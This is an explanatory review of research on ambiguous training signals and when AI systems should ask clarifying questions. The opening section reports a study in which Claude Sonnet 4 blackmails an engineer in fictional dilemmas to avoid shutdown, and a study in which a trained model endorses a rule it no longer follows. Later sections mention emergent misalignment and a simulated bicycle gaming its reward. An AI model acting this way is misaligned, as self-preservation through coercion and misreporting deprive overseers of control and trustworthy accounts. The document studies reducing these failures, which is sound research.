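A developer who knows about a rival reading can add examples on which the two readings differ, or explain to the model which reading the existing examples were meant to teach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these dilemmas on average.

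Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on this advice also behaved best in a broader automated audit.

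One explanation is that good behaviour alone fits both a narrow reading, "avoid this kind of trap", and the broad one that Anthropic wanted, while the reasons favour the broad one. The experiments don't quite establish this. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%. But the rewriting may have improved the responses in ways other than giving better reasons.

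Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, kept the training examples identical and changed only the explanation. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents describes dispatchers that follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as how few runs they have had this year and never mentions price. The other describes dispatchers that maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained each model on one set of documents and then on the same 8,192 examples, in which both rules select the same crew.

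When the rules later selected different crews, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined which rule each model learned from the examples. Baines and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with first showing this kind of effect, earlier in 2026.

The effect was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Yet in ordinary conversation the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who asked it which rule it followed would have got the wrong answer.

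The documents also helped less with rules that were missing from the examples. In one experiment, the team left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the training examples. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. When the team used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, in a version without written reasoning, the documents increased compliance with the charter by only 8 percentage points. Most of these results come from one training run each in an invented world, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods.

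Examples that separate the readings seem to work better than explanations, and a few may be enough, as with the randomly placed coins in CoinRun. Similarly, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and fine-tuning it on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. Other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to undo, according to the paper. A few stray examples that favour the wrong reading could have just as strong an effect, so a developer who relies on explanations also has to check the data for them.

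## When is a difference between two readings trivial?

The methods so far find rival readings but mostly leave people to judge whether a difference matters. To make this judgement itself, a system needs a definition of a trivial difference. Researchers have used at least three. Looser definitions treat more differences as trivial, so they leave fewer questions to ask.

As a test, suppose the hospital's labelled chest X-rays include none of three kinds of image: a collapsed lung without a drain, a drain without a collapsed lung, and scans too blurred to tell. The intended label for each kind could be yes or no, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings fit the labelled data.

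### The same outputs

DivDis uses the strictest definition, counting two readings as one if they agree on every unlabelled target case. Lee and colleagues chose it partly for convenience, because nobody can compare infinitely many functions, but there are at most 2ⁿ ways to label *n* images yes or no.

If the unlabelled set contains all three kinds of image, all eight readings stay separate. If the hospital collects it from people who have just walked in, none of whom has a drain, the second kind never occurs and only four readings remain. If the hospital collects it from a ward where every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does, "collapsed lung" and "drain present" become the same reading, and no method that relies on disagreement in that set can separate them. Benoit and colleagues point out that DivDis and D-BAT should both fall to chance as the shortcut comes to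 match the intended rule on all the unlabelled data.

Lee and colleagues write that the set can be seen as specifying the differences "most important to us". It can, but whoever collects the images may have chosen them because they were easy to get, perhaps without realizing that this determines which disagreements the system can surface. The set also still includes the blurred scans, so excluding them requires a looser definition.

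### The same best behaviour

Two readings can differ in their outputs and still lead a system to act in the same way. The theory of this is most developed for reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes. Systems often have to infer these functions from people's choices. Even if two reward functions differ in nearly every number, they can have the same optimal policy, which is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward.

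Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to produce such pairs. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward *R*:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and ends up in state *s*′. The discount factor γ is how much a reward still counts if it comes one step later.

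Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the hall. Under *R*, it earns 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that γ is 0.5 and that the potential is 0 in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. The last two columns give the total reward if the robot acts optimally after the step.

| Step | *R* | Added term | *R*′ | Total under *R* | Total under *R*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
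| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −4 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Hall to hall | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Under both *R* and *R*′, the total reward for choosing the kitchen is 1 higher than for choosing the hall, from either room. This holds even though *R*′ gives the hall the higher reward at each single step, since 2 is more than 1 and −2 is more than −3. Over a whole route, the added terms cancel out except for the potential of the starting room, so *R*′ lowers the total by 4 for every plan that starts in the hall and by nothing for every plan that starts in the kitchen. A system therefore has no need to ask its owner whether walking to the hall is worth 0 or 2, because the answer would not change which plan is best.

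Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change what the agent does. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at its goal. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and moves away have no extra penalty, riding forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does best by never arriving. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, the move back also loses the 3, and the round trip loses 2 points overall. Klassen quotes researchers who reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal and not punished it for driving away.

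Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment. If the environment is known, many more changes are safe. In the kitchen example, a penalty of 100 for walking into the hall changes nothing, because the robot already had no reason to leave the kitchen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set. Two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

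average of [*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΨ(*s*′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are best under *R*₁. Ψ(*s*) is the most that the agent can earn from *s* onwards under *R*₂. So the reward for a bad action can take any value that keeps the action worse than the best one.

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data would leave several candidates. They then ask whether the use can tolerate what the data leave open. Write *f*(*R*) for the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) for whatever the system needs to compute from it. The data are sufficient if

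*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

Most of the data sources studied are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. One exception is error-free comparisons between outcomes. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we still don't know whether they would choose a guaranteed B over a coin toss between A and C, and an agent that faces chance events may need to know this.

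A similar result holds for language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization (2023)* proves that adding any amount to a reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, as long as the amount depends only on the prompt. So if one reward model scores every answer to a medical question 10 points higher than another does, nobody needs to decide which is right.

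The hospital can also ignore some numerical differences. Suppose that missing a collapsed lung is 10 times as bad as a false alarm under one reading and 20 times as bad under another. Under the first, the hospital should call a doctor when the chance of a collapse is above 1/11, or 9%, and under the second, when it is above 1/21, or 5%. The difference matters only if some patients have a chance between 5% and 9%. If the hospital repeats every blurred scan anyway, the eight readings reduce to four.

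### The same decision

An optimal policy covers every situation the system could meet, but people often have only one choice to make. Suppose the hospital is deciding only what to do with walk-in patients whose scans clearly show a collapsed lung and no drain. Four of the eight readings favour calling a doctor, and the other four favour sending the patients home. If all eight are equally likely, identifying the intended one takes three yes-or-no questions, but a single label on a scan of this kind is enough to show which group of four it belongs to.

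Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, developed a method for finding the right group without identifying the reading. They call it equivalence class edge cutting, and it works like this:

1. Group the readings by the action that each one favours.
2. Draw a line, or edge, between every two readings in different groups. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
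3. For each possible question, calculate the weight of the edges that the answer is expected to cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the reading at either end.
4. Ask the question that cuts the most weight for its cost, and repeat until no edges are left.

In the hospital, 4 × 4 = 16 edges join the two groups of four, and each edge has a weight of 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64.

| Image to label | Readings left in each group | Edges cut | Information about the reading |
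|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 4 and 0 | 16 | 1 bit |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | 2 and 2 | 12 | 1 bit |
| Blurred scan | 2 and 2 | 12 | 1 bit |

Edge cutting picks the first image and then stops. A system that chose images to maximize information about the reading would rank all three equally, and if it asked about them in random order, it would need two questions on average before the hospital could act.

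The waste can be much greater. Golovin and colleagues describe a case with *n* equally likely readings, all but one of which favour the same action. Each question asks whether one particular reading is the intended one. Asking about the exception settles the decision immediately, but a system that only tries to eliminate readings has no basis for choosing among the questions and needs about *n*/2 of them. With 1,000 readings, that is about 500 questions instead of one. This case looks a lot like that of Soares's system with its wind patterns.

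Some questions are useful only in combination, so it isn't enough to choose whichever one tells us most about the right action. Say two clinics each recorded collapsed lungs as either 1 or 0, and the hospital wants to know whether it can merge their records unchanged. It can if both used the same convention. Asking either clinic alone leaves the odds at 50:50, so each question looks worthless when judged by itself. With edge cutting, this case starts with four readings and four edges. The first answer cuts three edges and the second cuts the last, so the first question counts as progress.

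Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected cost of edge cutting is at most

2 ln(1/*p*) + 1

times that of the best possible strategy, where *p* is the probability of the least likely reading. For the eight readings this comes to 5.2, though the method actually does as well as possible there. If the least likely reading has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the factor is 19. That is a weak promise, but finding the best strategy is computationally intractable, and in general so is guaranteeing a much better factor.

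This version of the method assumes that answers contain no errors, as *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing (2021)* also states when describing the algorithm. Golovin and colleagues handle some errors by grouping again. If exactly one answer will be wrong, they replace each reading with several copies, each with a different answer reversed, and put the copies of each reading in one group. The system then doesn't have to find out which answer was wrong.

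One experiment tested a faster approximation of the grouping method on finding which of four economic theories best describes how a person gambles. Three of the theories have adjustable numbers, such as how much someone dislikes losses, and the system didn't need to determine their values. With simulated people and fixed numbers, the approximation clearly beat choosing questions by information gain. When the numbers could vary, information gain did slightly better. So grouping doesn't guarantee fewer questions in practice, at least when an approximation replaces the full method.

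### When more than one answer will do

So far each reading has favoured a single action, but often several would be acceptable. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) give the examples of a person who would be happy with any horror film and a robot that can press a button without knowing exactly where it is. They define a decision region as the set of readings for which a given decision would succeed. Regions can overlap, and the system can stop asking once all the remaining readings lie inside a single region.

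When different decisions suit overlapping sets of readings, differences can't be judged two at a time. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, and each of three drugs treats a different pair of them. Any two illnesses share a drug, so the difference between them looks trivial, but no drug treats all three. With edges only between pairs, there would be nothing left to ask, and the doctor would still not know which drug to prescribe. Javdani and colleagues therefore link larger sets of readings, in this case three, whenever no single decision suits them all. The doctor can then choose a drug after ruling out any one illness. With sets of size *k*, the method needs at most *k* ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, which is Golovin and colleagues' result when *k* is 2.

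Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study what a system can learn when each case has a set of correct answers and any one of them will do, as when a theorem has many valid proofs. They compare three kinds of training data: the full set of correct answers, a yes or no to an answer the system proposes, and demonstrations, which show one correct answer chosen by someone else.

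One of their examples, put into everyday terms, concerns a program that writes to patients in English, French or German. Under nearly all the readings, English is always acceptable, and so is either French or German, depending on the patient. There are a huge number of these readings because they can divide up the patients in any way. Under one further reading, English is never acceptable and the other two always are. The program only needs to ask whether English is acceptable, and never has to find out which patients can be written to in German. If the answer is yes, it can always write in English, and if the answer is no, it can always write in French.

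But suppose the program learns only from old letters, and the staff wrote all of them in French or German. These letters fit both kinds of reading, so the program can't learn from them whether English is acceptable, however many it sees. It has no safe choice either, because English might be wrong for everyone, and French might be wrong for any patient it hasn't seen a letter to. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such a set of readings cannot be learned from demonstrations in general, though one yes-or-no answer is enough.

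Even where demonstrations work, they can be far less efficient than the other two kinds of data. If each case has at most ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with 1/ε for the others. With two correct answers and a target of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants. Supervised fine-tuning of language models typically uses one correct output per prompt, so this is a fairly strong argument for letting a system ask.

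### Trivial today, important tomorrow

All these definitions depend on a set of cases or decisions that can change. If the hospital saves money by no longer repeating blurred scans, the labels given to those scans will determine who gets treated. The penalty of 100 for walking into the hall stops being harmless once somebody wants the robot to fetch a parcel from there.

Skalse and colleagues show that two readings that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can diverge sharply when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that stops at the ward or the laboratory equally often. One reading gives 1 point for either stop, and another gives 10 for the ward and −8 for the laboratory. Both average 1 point per ride, so they lead to the same behaviour, and nobody could tell them apart by watching the robot's owner make the same trips. Then an engineer changes the lift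 so that it always goes to the laboratory. The ride is now worth 1 under the first reading and −8 under the second. If taking the stairs is worth 0, the robot should take the lift under the first reading and the stairs under the second.

Their theorem is more general. Suppose the data reveal only such averages, and the outcome probabilities then change for some actions. For any choice of values, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives those actions exactly those values in the new environment. But the result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. A person could settle this case by directly comparing a stop at the ward with a stop at the laboratory, but the system would have to ask before the answer made any difference.

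One could instead call a difference trivial only if it would not change the best behaviour in any task. But Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every task only when they differ by a constant. A model using this definition would have to ask about practically every difference, which is the mistake Soares's imaginary system made.

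A more practical reply is to judge whether a difference is trivial by the cases where the system will be used, even if the questions have to come from somewhere else. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their system picks the question whose answer is expected to produce the most agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from those still plausible after it. The designer chooses the measure of agreement, such as whether both functions rank a set of behaviours in the same order, and can calculate it on cases from the setting where the system will be used.

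In one experiment, the system asked questions about a simulated Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, but had to learn a reward that would work for a different arm. In another, it learned what counts as good writing from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum. The method beat the usual information-gain approach in both, and by up to 85% across the paper's experiments on transfer to new settings, but all the answers came from simulated people. On the Reddit data, the version designed to match people's choices did better than the version designed to match rankings, even when Ellis and colleagues scored both on rankings, so choosing the right measure isn't straightforward. The method also requires someone to know in advance where the system will be used.

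Amin and colleagues offer an approach for when nobody knows whether a difference will matter. They separate the goal of each task from a person's lasting preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbours when parking a car. For each new task, the system proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. If the person's preferences contain *d* unknown numbers, the number of corrections is at most proportional to *d*² log(*d*/ε), regardless of the number or order of tasks. The system can therefore leave a difference alone until a task makes it matter. However, someone has to check every proposal, including the good ones, and if they check only after the system has acted, the first correction may come after a patient has gone home untreated.

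A system can also keep its readings once it has made a decision. After the hospital labels its one image, four readings remain, and storing them takes almost no space. DivDis, by contrast, keeps only the head that did best. A system that kept all four could record that it skipped the question about blurred scans because the hospital repeats them, and ask the question if the hospital stops. But the X-rays themselves would not show that the hospital had stopped, so someone would have to tell the system.

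## When is a question worth a person's time?

Even after filtering out trivial differences, a system may have more questions than anyone wants to answer, so it has to choose which to ask first and when to stop. Golovin and colleagues' edge cutting accounts for which readings favour different actions but not for how bad the wrong action would be, so sending a patient home untreated counts as much as wasting a minute.

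### Two ways to score a question

Let *b* be the system's belief, which gives each reading a probability, and let *b*′ be its belief after it hears an answer. The expected information gain of a question is

information gain = *H*(*b*) − average *H*(*b*′),

where *H* is the entropy of the belief in bits, and the average runs over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. It measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the intended reading. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956.

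The value of information, which decision theorists worked out a few years later, measures how much the answer should improve what happens next. If *V*(*b*) is the expected outcome of the best action under belief *b*, then

value of information = average *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*).

A question is worth asking if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose the hospital's system has an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and no drain. Reading L ("collapsed lung") tells it to flag the image for a doctor. Reading D ("drain present") tells it not to, perhaps because the hospital wanted a model that finds drains. The system gives L a probability of 0.1 and D a probability of 0.9, and the losses are as follows:

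| Action | Loss if L is the intended reading | Loss if D is the intended reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the image | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Don't flag it | 100 | 0 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Flagging is the better guess, even though D is much more likely. If a radiologist could say for certain which reading is right, the expected loss would fall from 4.5 to zero, so the answer is worth 4.5, although it carries only 0.47 bits of information.

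The system could also ask how to label a blurred scan. It assigns yes and no equal probability, and a wrong guess has a loss of only 0.2 because the hospital repeats blurred scans anyway. The answer would provide a full bit of information but be worth just 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Ranking the questions by information gain puts the blurred scan first, while ranking them by value of information puts the collapsed lung first, because that answer is worth 45 times as much. If each question takes radiologist time worth 1, the system should ask only about the collapsed lung.

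The question's value of 4.5 comes entirely from the answer "D", which prevents a false alarm. The answer "L" changes nothing because the system was going to flag the image anyway. The question would still be worth 4.5 if the penalty for missing a collapsed lung were 1,000 instead of 100. So high stakes don't make a question valuable when the system already has a safe action with a low penalty.

The question is worth most when both actions look equally bad, which happens here when L has a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The answer is then worth 4.8 and carries 0.28 bits of information. If L and D were equally likely, the answer would carry 1 bit but be worth only 2.5.

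These figures are for one image. If one answer settled 1,000 blurred scans, it would be worth 100, and the system should ask. So the number of cases an answer settles matters as much as the loss on each.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that there is no limit to how badly information gain can rank questions. The proof uses a fair coin whose outcome hardly matters and a biased coin whose outcome matters a lot. Information gain always ranks the fair coin first. As the loss from a wrong guess about that coin shrinks, the value of learning its outcome falls towards zero as a share of the best available value.

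The two measures do agree for one kind of task. If the system's only job is to state probabilities, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, then information gain and value of information are the same number. Tuisov also proves an upper limit for other tasks:

value of information ≤ *L* × √(*I* / 2),

where *L* is the largest possible loss and *I* is the information gain in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). An answer that carries no information is therefore worth nothing. But the limit is loose when losses are large. For the collapsed lung it is 40, compared with an actual value of 4.5. With a possible loss of 100, even an answer that carries 0.001 nats could be worth up to 2.2, so a system can't dismiss a question just because it is nearly sure of the answer.

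### Splitting the possibilities evenly

Information gain is still popular, partly because it needs no estimate of losses. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use it to choose a language model's questions. In their version of the game 20 Questions, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and writes five possible questions. It then answers each question for each animal on its list. A question's score is

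−Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*,

where *pₖ* is the share of animals for which the *k*-th answer is correct. The system asks the question with the highest score, adds the player's answer to its requirements and starts again with a new list.

If 10 of the 20 animals are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" scores 1 bit. If only one has a pouch, "Does it have a pouch?" scores 0.29 bits. Among yes-or-no questions, one that splits the list evenly always scores highest. Questions with more possible answers can score higher, and reading out the whole list and asking which animal it is scores highest of all. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that this would make the user examine every option, so they favour questions with a few answers that divide the possibilities evenly.

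The score treats all the listed animals as equally likely because the model's own probabilities may not match what the user has in mind. To test this choice, the researchers rated how highly the model ranked the right animal after ten questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5-turbo got 6.2 with equal probabilities, 4.1 with its own probabilities and 4.9 when it wrote one question at a time. GPT-4o-mini got 6.8, 6.0 and 5.5. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote five questions and picked one by its own judgement, it did almost as well as with equal probabilities, at 6.6.

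The method helped more with programming. Here a question is a test input, and the user replies with the output the program should give. On 47 competition problems, about 35% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct at the start. After four questions, this rose to 87% with information gain and 75% without it. A correct program stood in for the user, so every answer was exact.

Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open when a system should stop asking questions, and in their experiments they treat every question as equally burdensome. The score also doesn't account for the stakes.

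Information gain can also serve as a training signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a model when the user's answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Across five customer-service agents, the trained model's questions raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions. With a more helpful user, the model could have earned its reward by asking vague ones.

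### Putting the stakes into the calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the second measure to language models. Their system repeats these steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each item on a list of possible intents, such as 15 diseases.
2. It writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change after hearing it.
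4. The system calculates the value of each question and subtracts a fixed cost.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

In one experiment, the value-based system played two guessing games. Each question deducted 0.05 points, while a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In one animal game, the system stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. A comparison system, which keeps asking until it reaches 90% confidence, needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In one medical game, the comparison system stopped after nine questions with 90% confidence in the wrong disease. The value-based system went on to question 13 and changed its diagnosis.

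The researchers also tested the method on recommending flights and shopping online, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives were tuned for each task and cost. That is good for a method that needs no tuning, but "matched" is a little generous. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for instance, it scored 14.14 on the two games combined, while asking a fixed number of questions scored 14.40. Its largest lead was 1.36 points, with Gemini at a cost of 0.05, but the lead is only 0.26 in another set of results in the paper's appendix for what appears to be the same setting.

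The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a system that asked nothing scored 0. If the model's estimates are right, the method shouldn't score below that system on average, because it can always act at once and asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, which were worth ten times as much.

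They acknowledge that treating every question as equally burdensome is another simplification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. A radiologist might answer a question easily before starting the day's scans but resent the same question halfway through one.

### Acting first and accepting a correction

A user's request often doesn't come with a list of its possible meanings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to write the possible meanings and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question under each meaning, drafts what it would do after each answer, and rates how well that would suit the user. It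 asks the best question if doing so still rates higher than acting now after subtracting a penalty for asking.

One test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. The table compares REVOIR with other methods that use the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Each range covers two groups, users whose preferences were available for training or as examples and new users.

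| Method | Preferences satisfied (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5–28.6 | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9–44.1 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 50.8–52.1 | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR | 56.0–58.8 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the system that always asks.

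Much of this success depended on how REVOIR represented its beliefs. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each possible preference and is given examples of other users' preferences. Another version calculated value in the same way, but it had no examples and compared a few complete sets of preferences instead of keeping separate probabilities. It satisfied only 33–36%, no better than an ordinary prompted agent at 36–37%.

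Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared the two measures directly by building a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model and the most generous allowance for long messages, the original REVOIR scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness after 5.6 questions, while the information-gain version scored 0.536 after 9.1. With the tightest allowance, both asked about two questions and scored 0.537 and 0.526. Answering without asking scored 0.495. The differences in correctness between the two versions are small, so the main benefit of using value was fewer questions.

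Most methods choose between asking and acting, and assume that the conversation ends once the system acts. REVOIR can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it. It calculates roughly

value of acting = reward now + *P*(correction) × (reward after the correction − cost of the correction).

Suppose the hospital's system is expected to receive ten images with a collapsed lung and no drain, and a false alarm has a loss of only 0.5. L still has a probability of 0.1. If nobody ever corrects the system, flagging all ten has an expected loss of 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Asking has a loss of only 1, so the system should ask first. But suppose a doctor who sees the first false alarm will send a quick note, which adds a loss of 0.1, and the system then stops flagging such images. The expected loss from flagging is now 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54, so the system should flag the first image and wait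 for the note.

REVOIR does adapt in this way. In the test with the small Llama model and the largest allowance, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 once the user could correct it, and the user made 1.3 corrections on average. Correctness hardly changed. The information-gain version asked 8.5 questions and still needed 1.7 corrections.

### When the correction doesn't come

This third option works only if someone notices the mistake in time, says what was wrong and can still undo the damage. Someone will notice a false alarm in time because a doctor looks at every flagged image. But if the system doesn't flag a collapsed lung, nobody may look at the image until the patient is back in an ambulance.

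REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning, regardless of whether the user would notice a particular mistake. A system that is 99% sure of the wrong meaning therefore predicts almost no corrections and has little reason to ask. A system that is very unsure predicts a correction most of the time, even from a user who isn't paying attention, which makes acting look safer in the cases where a question may be most useful.

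People also give less helpful corrections than simulated users do. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026), 19 people worked with an AI agent on planning tasks such as delivery routes. Each person knew facts that were missing from the agent's records, for instance that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. The software told these people whether each plan was wrong, an advantage that many users lack.

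Even when rejections came without an explanation, the share of unworkable plans fell from 32.9% at first to 7.6% after up to two revisions. A dispatcher can give this kind of feedback by rejecting a route before any van leaves, but a doctor has nothing to reject when a flag fails to appear.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar evidence when human judges played the user in 89 logged conversations. In 72 of them, the judges agreed with the simulated user about whether the last answer was satisfactory. The simulated user rejected 18 answers, 10 of which the judges would have accepted. Six of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so the simulated user caught six mistakes that the judges missed.

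REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues have so far been tested only with simulated users, which probably makes them look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. REVOIR did perform well when its simulated user gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", one time in five, but that test didn't cover users who accept a wrong answer.

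### The model's own estimates

An estimate of the value of information is only as accurate as the numbers that go into it, and in these systems a language model supplies most of them. REVOIR's model writes the possible meanings, gives them weights, predicts the user's answers and rates its own drafts. If it doesn't list the intended meaning, that meaning has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the calculated value of asking. In the hospital example, a system that had learned only D would put the value of asking about an untreated collapsed lung at zero. So the calculation can't replace the search for rival readings. It also requires losses, such as the 100 and the 5, that have to come from somewhere else.

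One way to check whether models can judge a question's value is to use tasks where a computer can calculate it exactly. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks of this kind. For each missing fact, a solver considers two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which it doesn't. It then finds the plan whose worse result across the two versions is as good as possible:

value of the fact = smallest over plans of [the larger of the plan's two losses].

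This measure needs no probabilities because it uses the worse case, whereas value of information uses an average. It is zero if one plan is best in both versions.

A fact can have a large effect on profit and still not be worth asking about. In one task, a factory that blends sweets has out-of-date prices for two syrups in its records. The new price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the planner loses nothing by not knowing it. The new price of maltose syrup does change the best blend, so the planner should ask about it.

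Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that matter with similar-sounding ones that don't. In a task where the agent schedules shared rides with two vehicles, for example, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. They tested four recent models without giving them a formula for choosing questions. One asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matching facts that didn't. This slight preference for useful facts disappeared on most of the larger tasks, where the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

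GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were much worse when it had to ask for the facts than when it had them all. Their average loss was 0.60 rather than 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is a useless one. Longer reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. Current models therefore seem to need an explicit calculation of a question's value, even though their estimates make that calculation unreliable.

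### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both score each question as if the system will act immediately after the answer. They can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination, such as asking each of the two clinics how it records collapsed lungs.

The planning tasks contain more realistic examples. In the shared-rides task, the agent's records also omit a rule that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes. If the agent knows only what is in its records, learning this rule is worth nothing, because the same plan is best with or without it. Once the agent knows all the other missing facts, learning the rule is worth 0.141 on the same scale of loss. The value of learning the 10:00 deadline for vehicle 1 falls instead, from 0.353 when the agent knows only its records to 0.007 once it knows everything else. *Sensitivity measures for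 engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that several pieces of information together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

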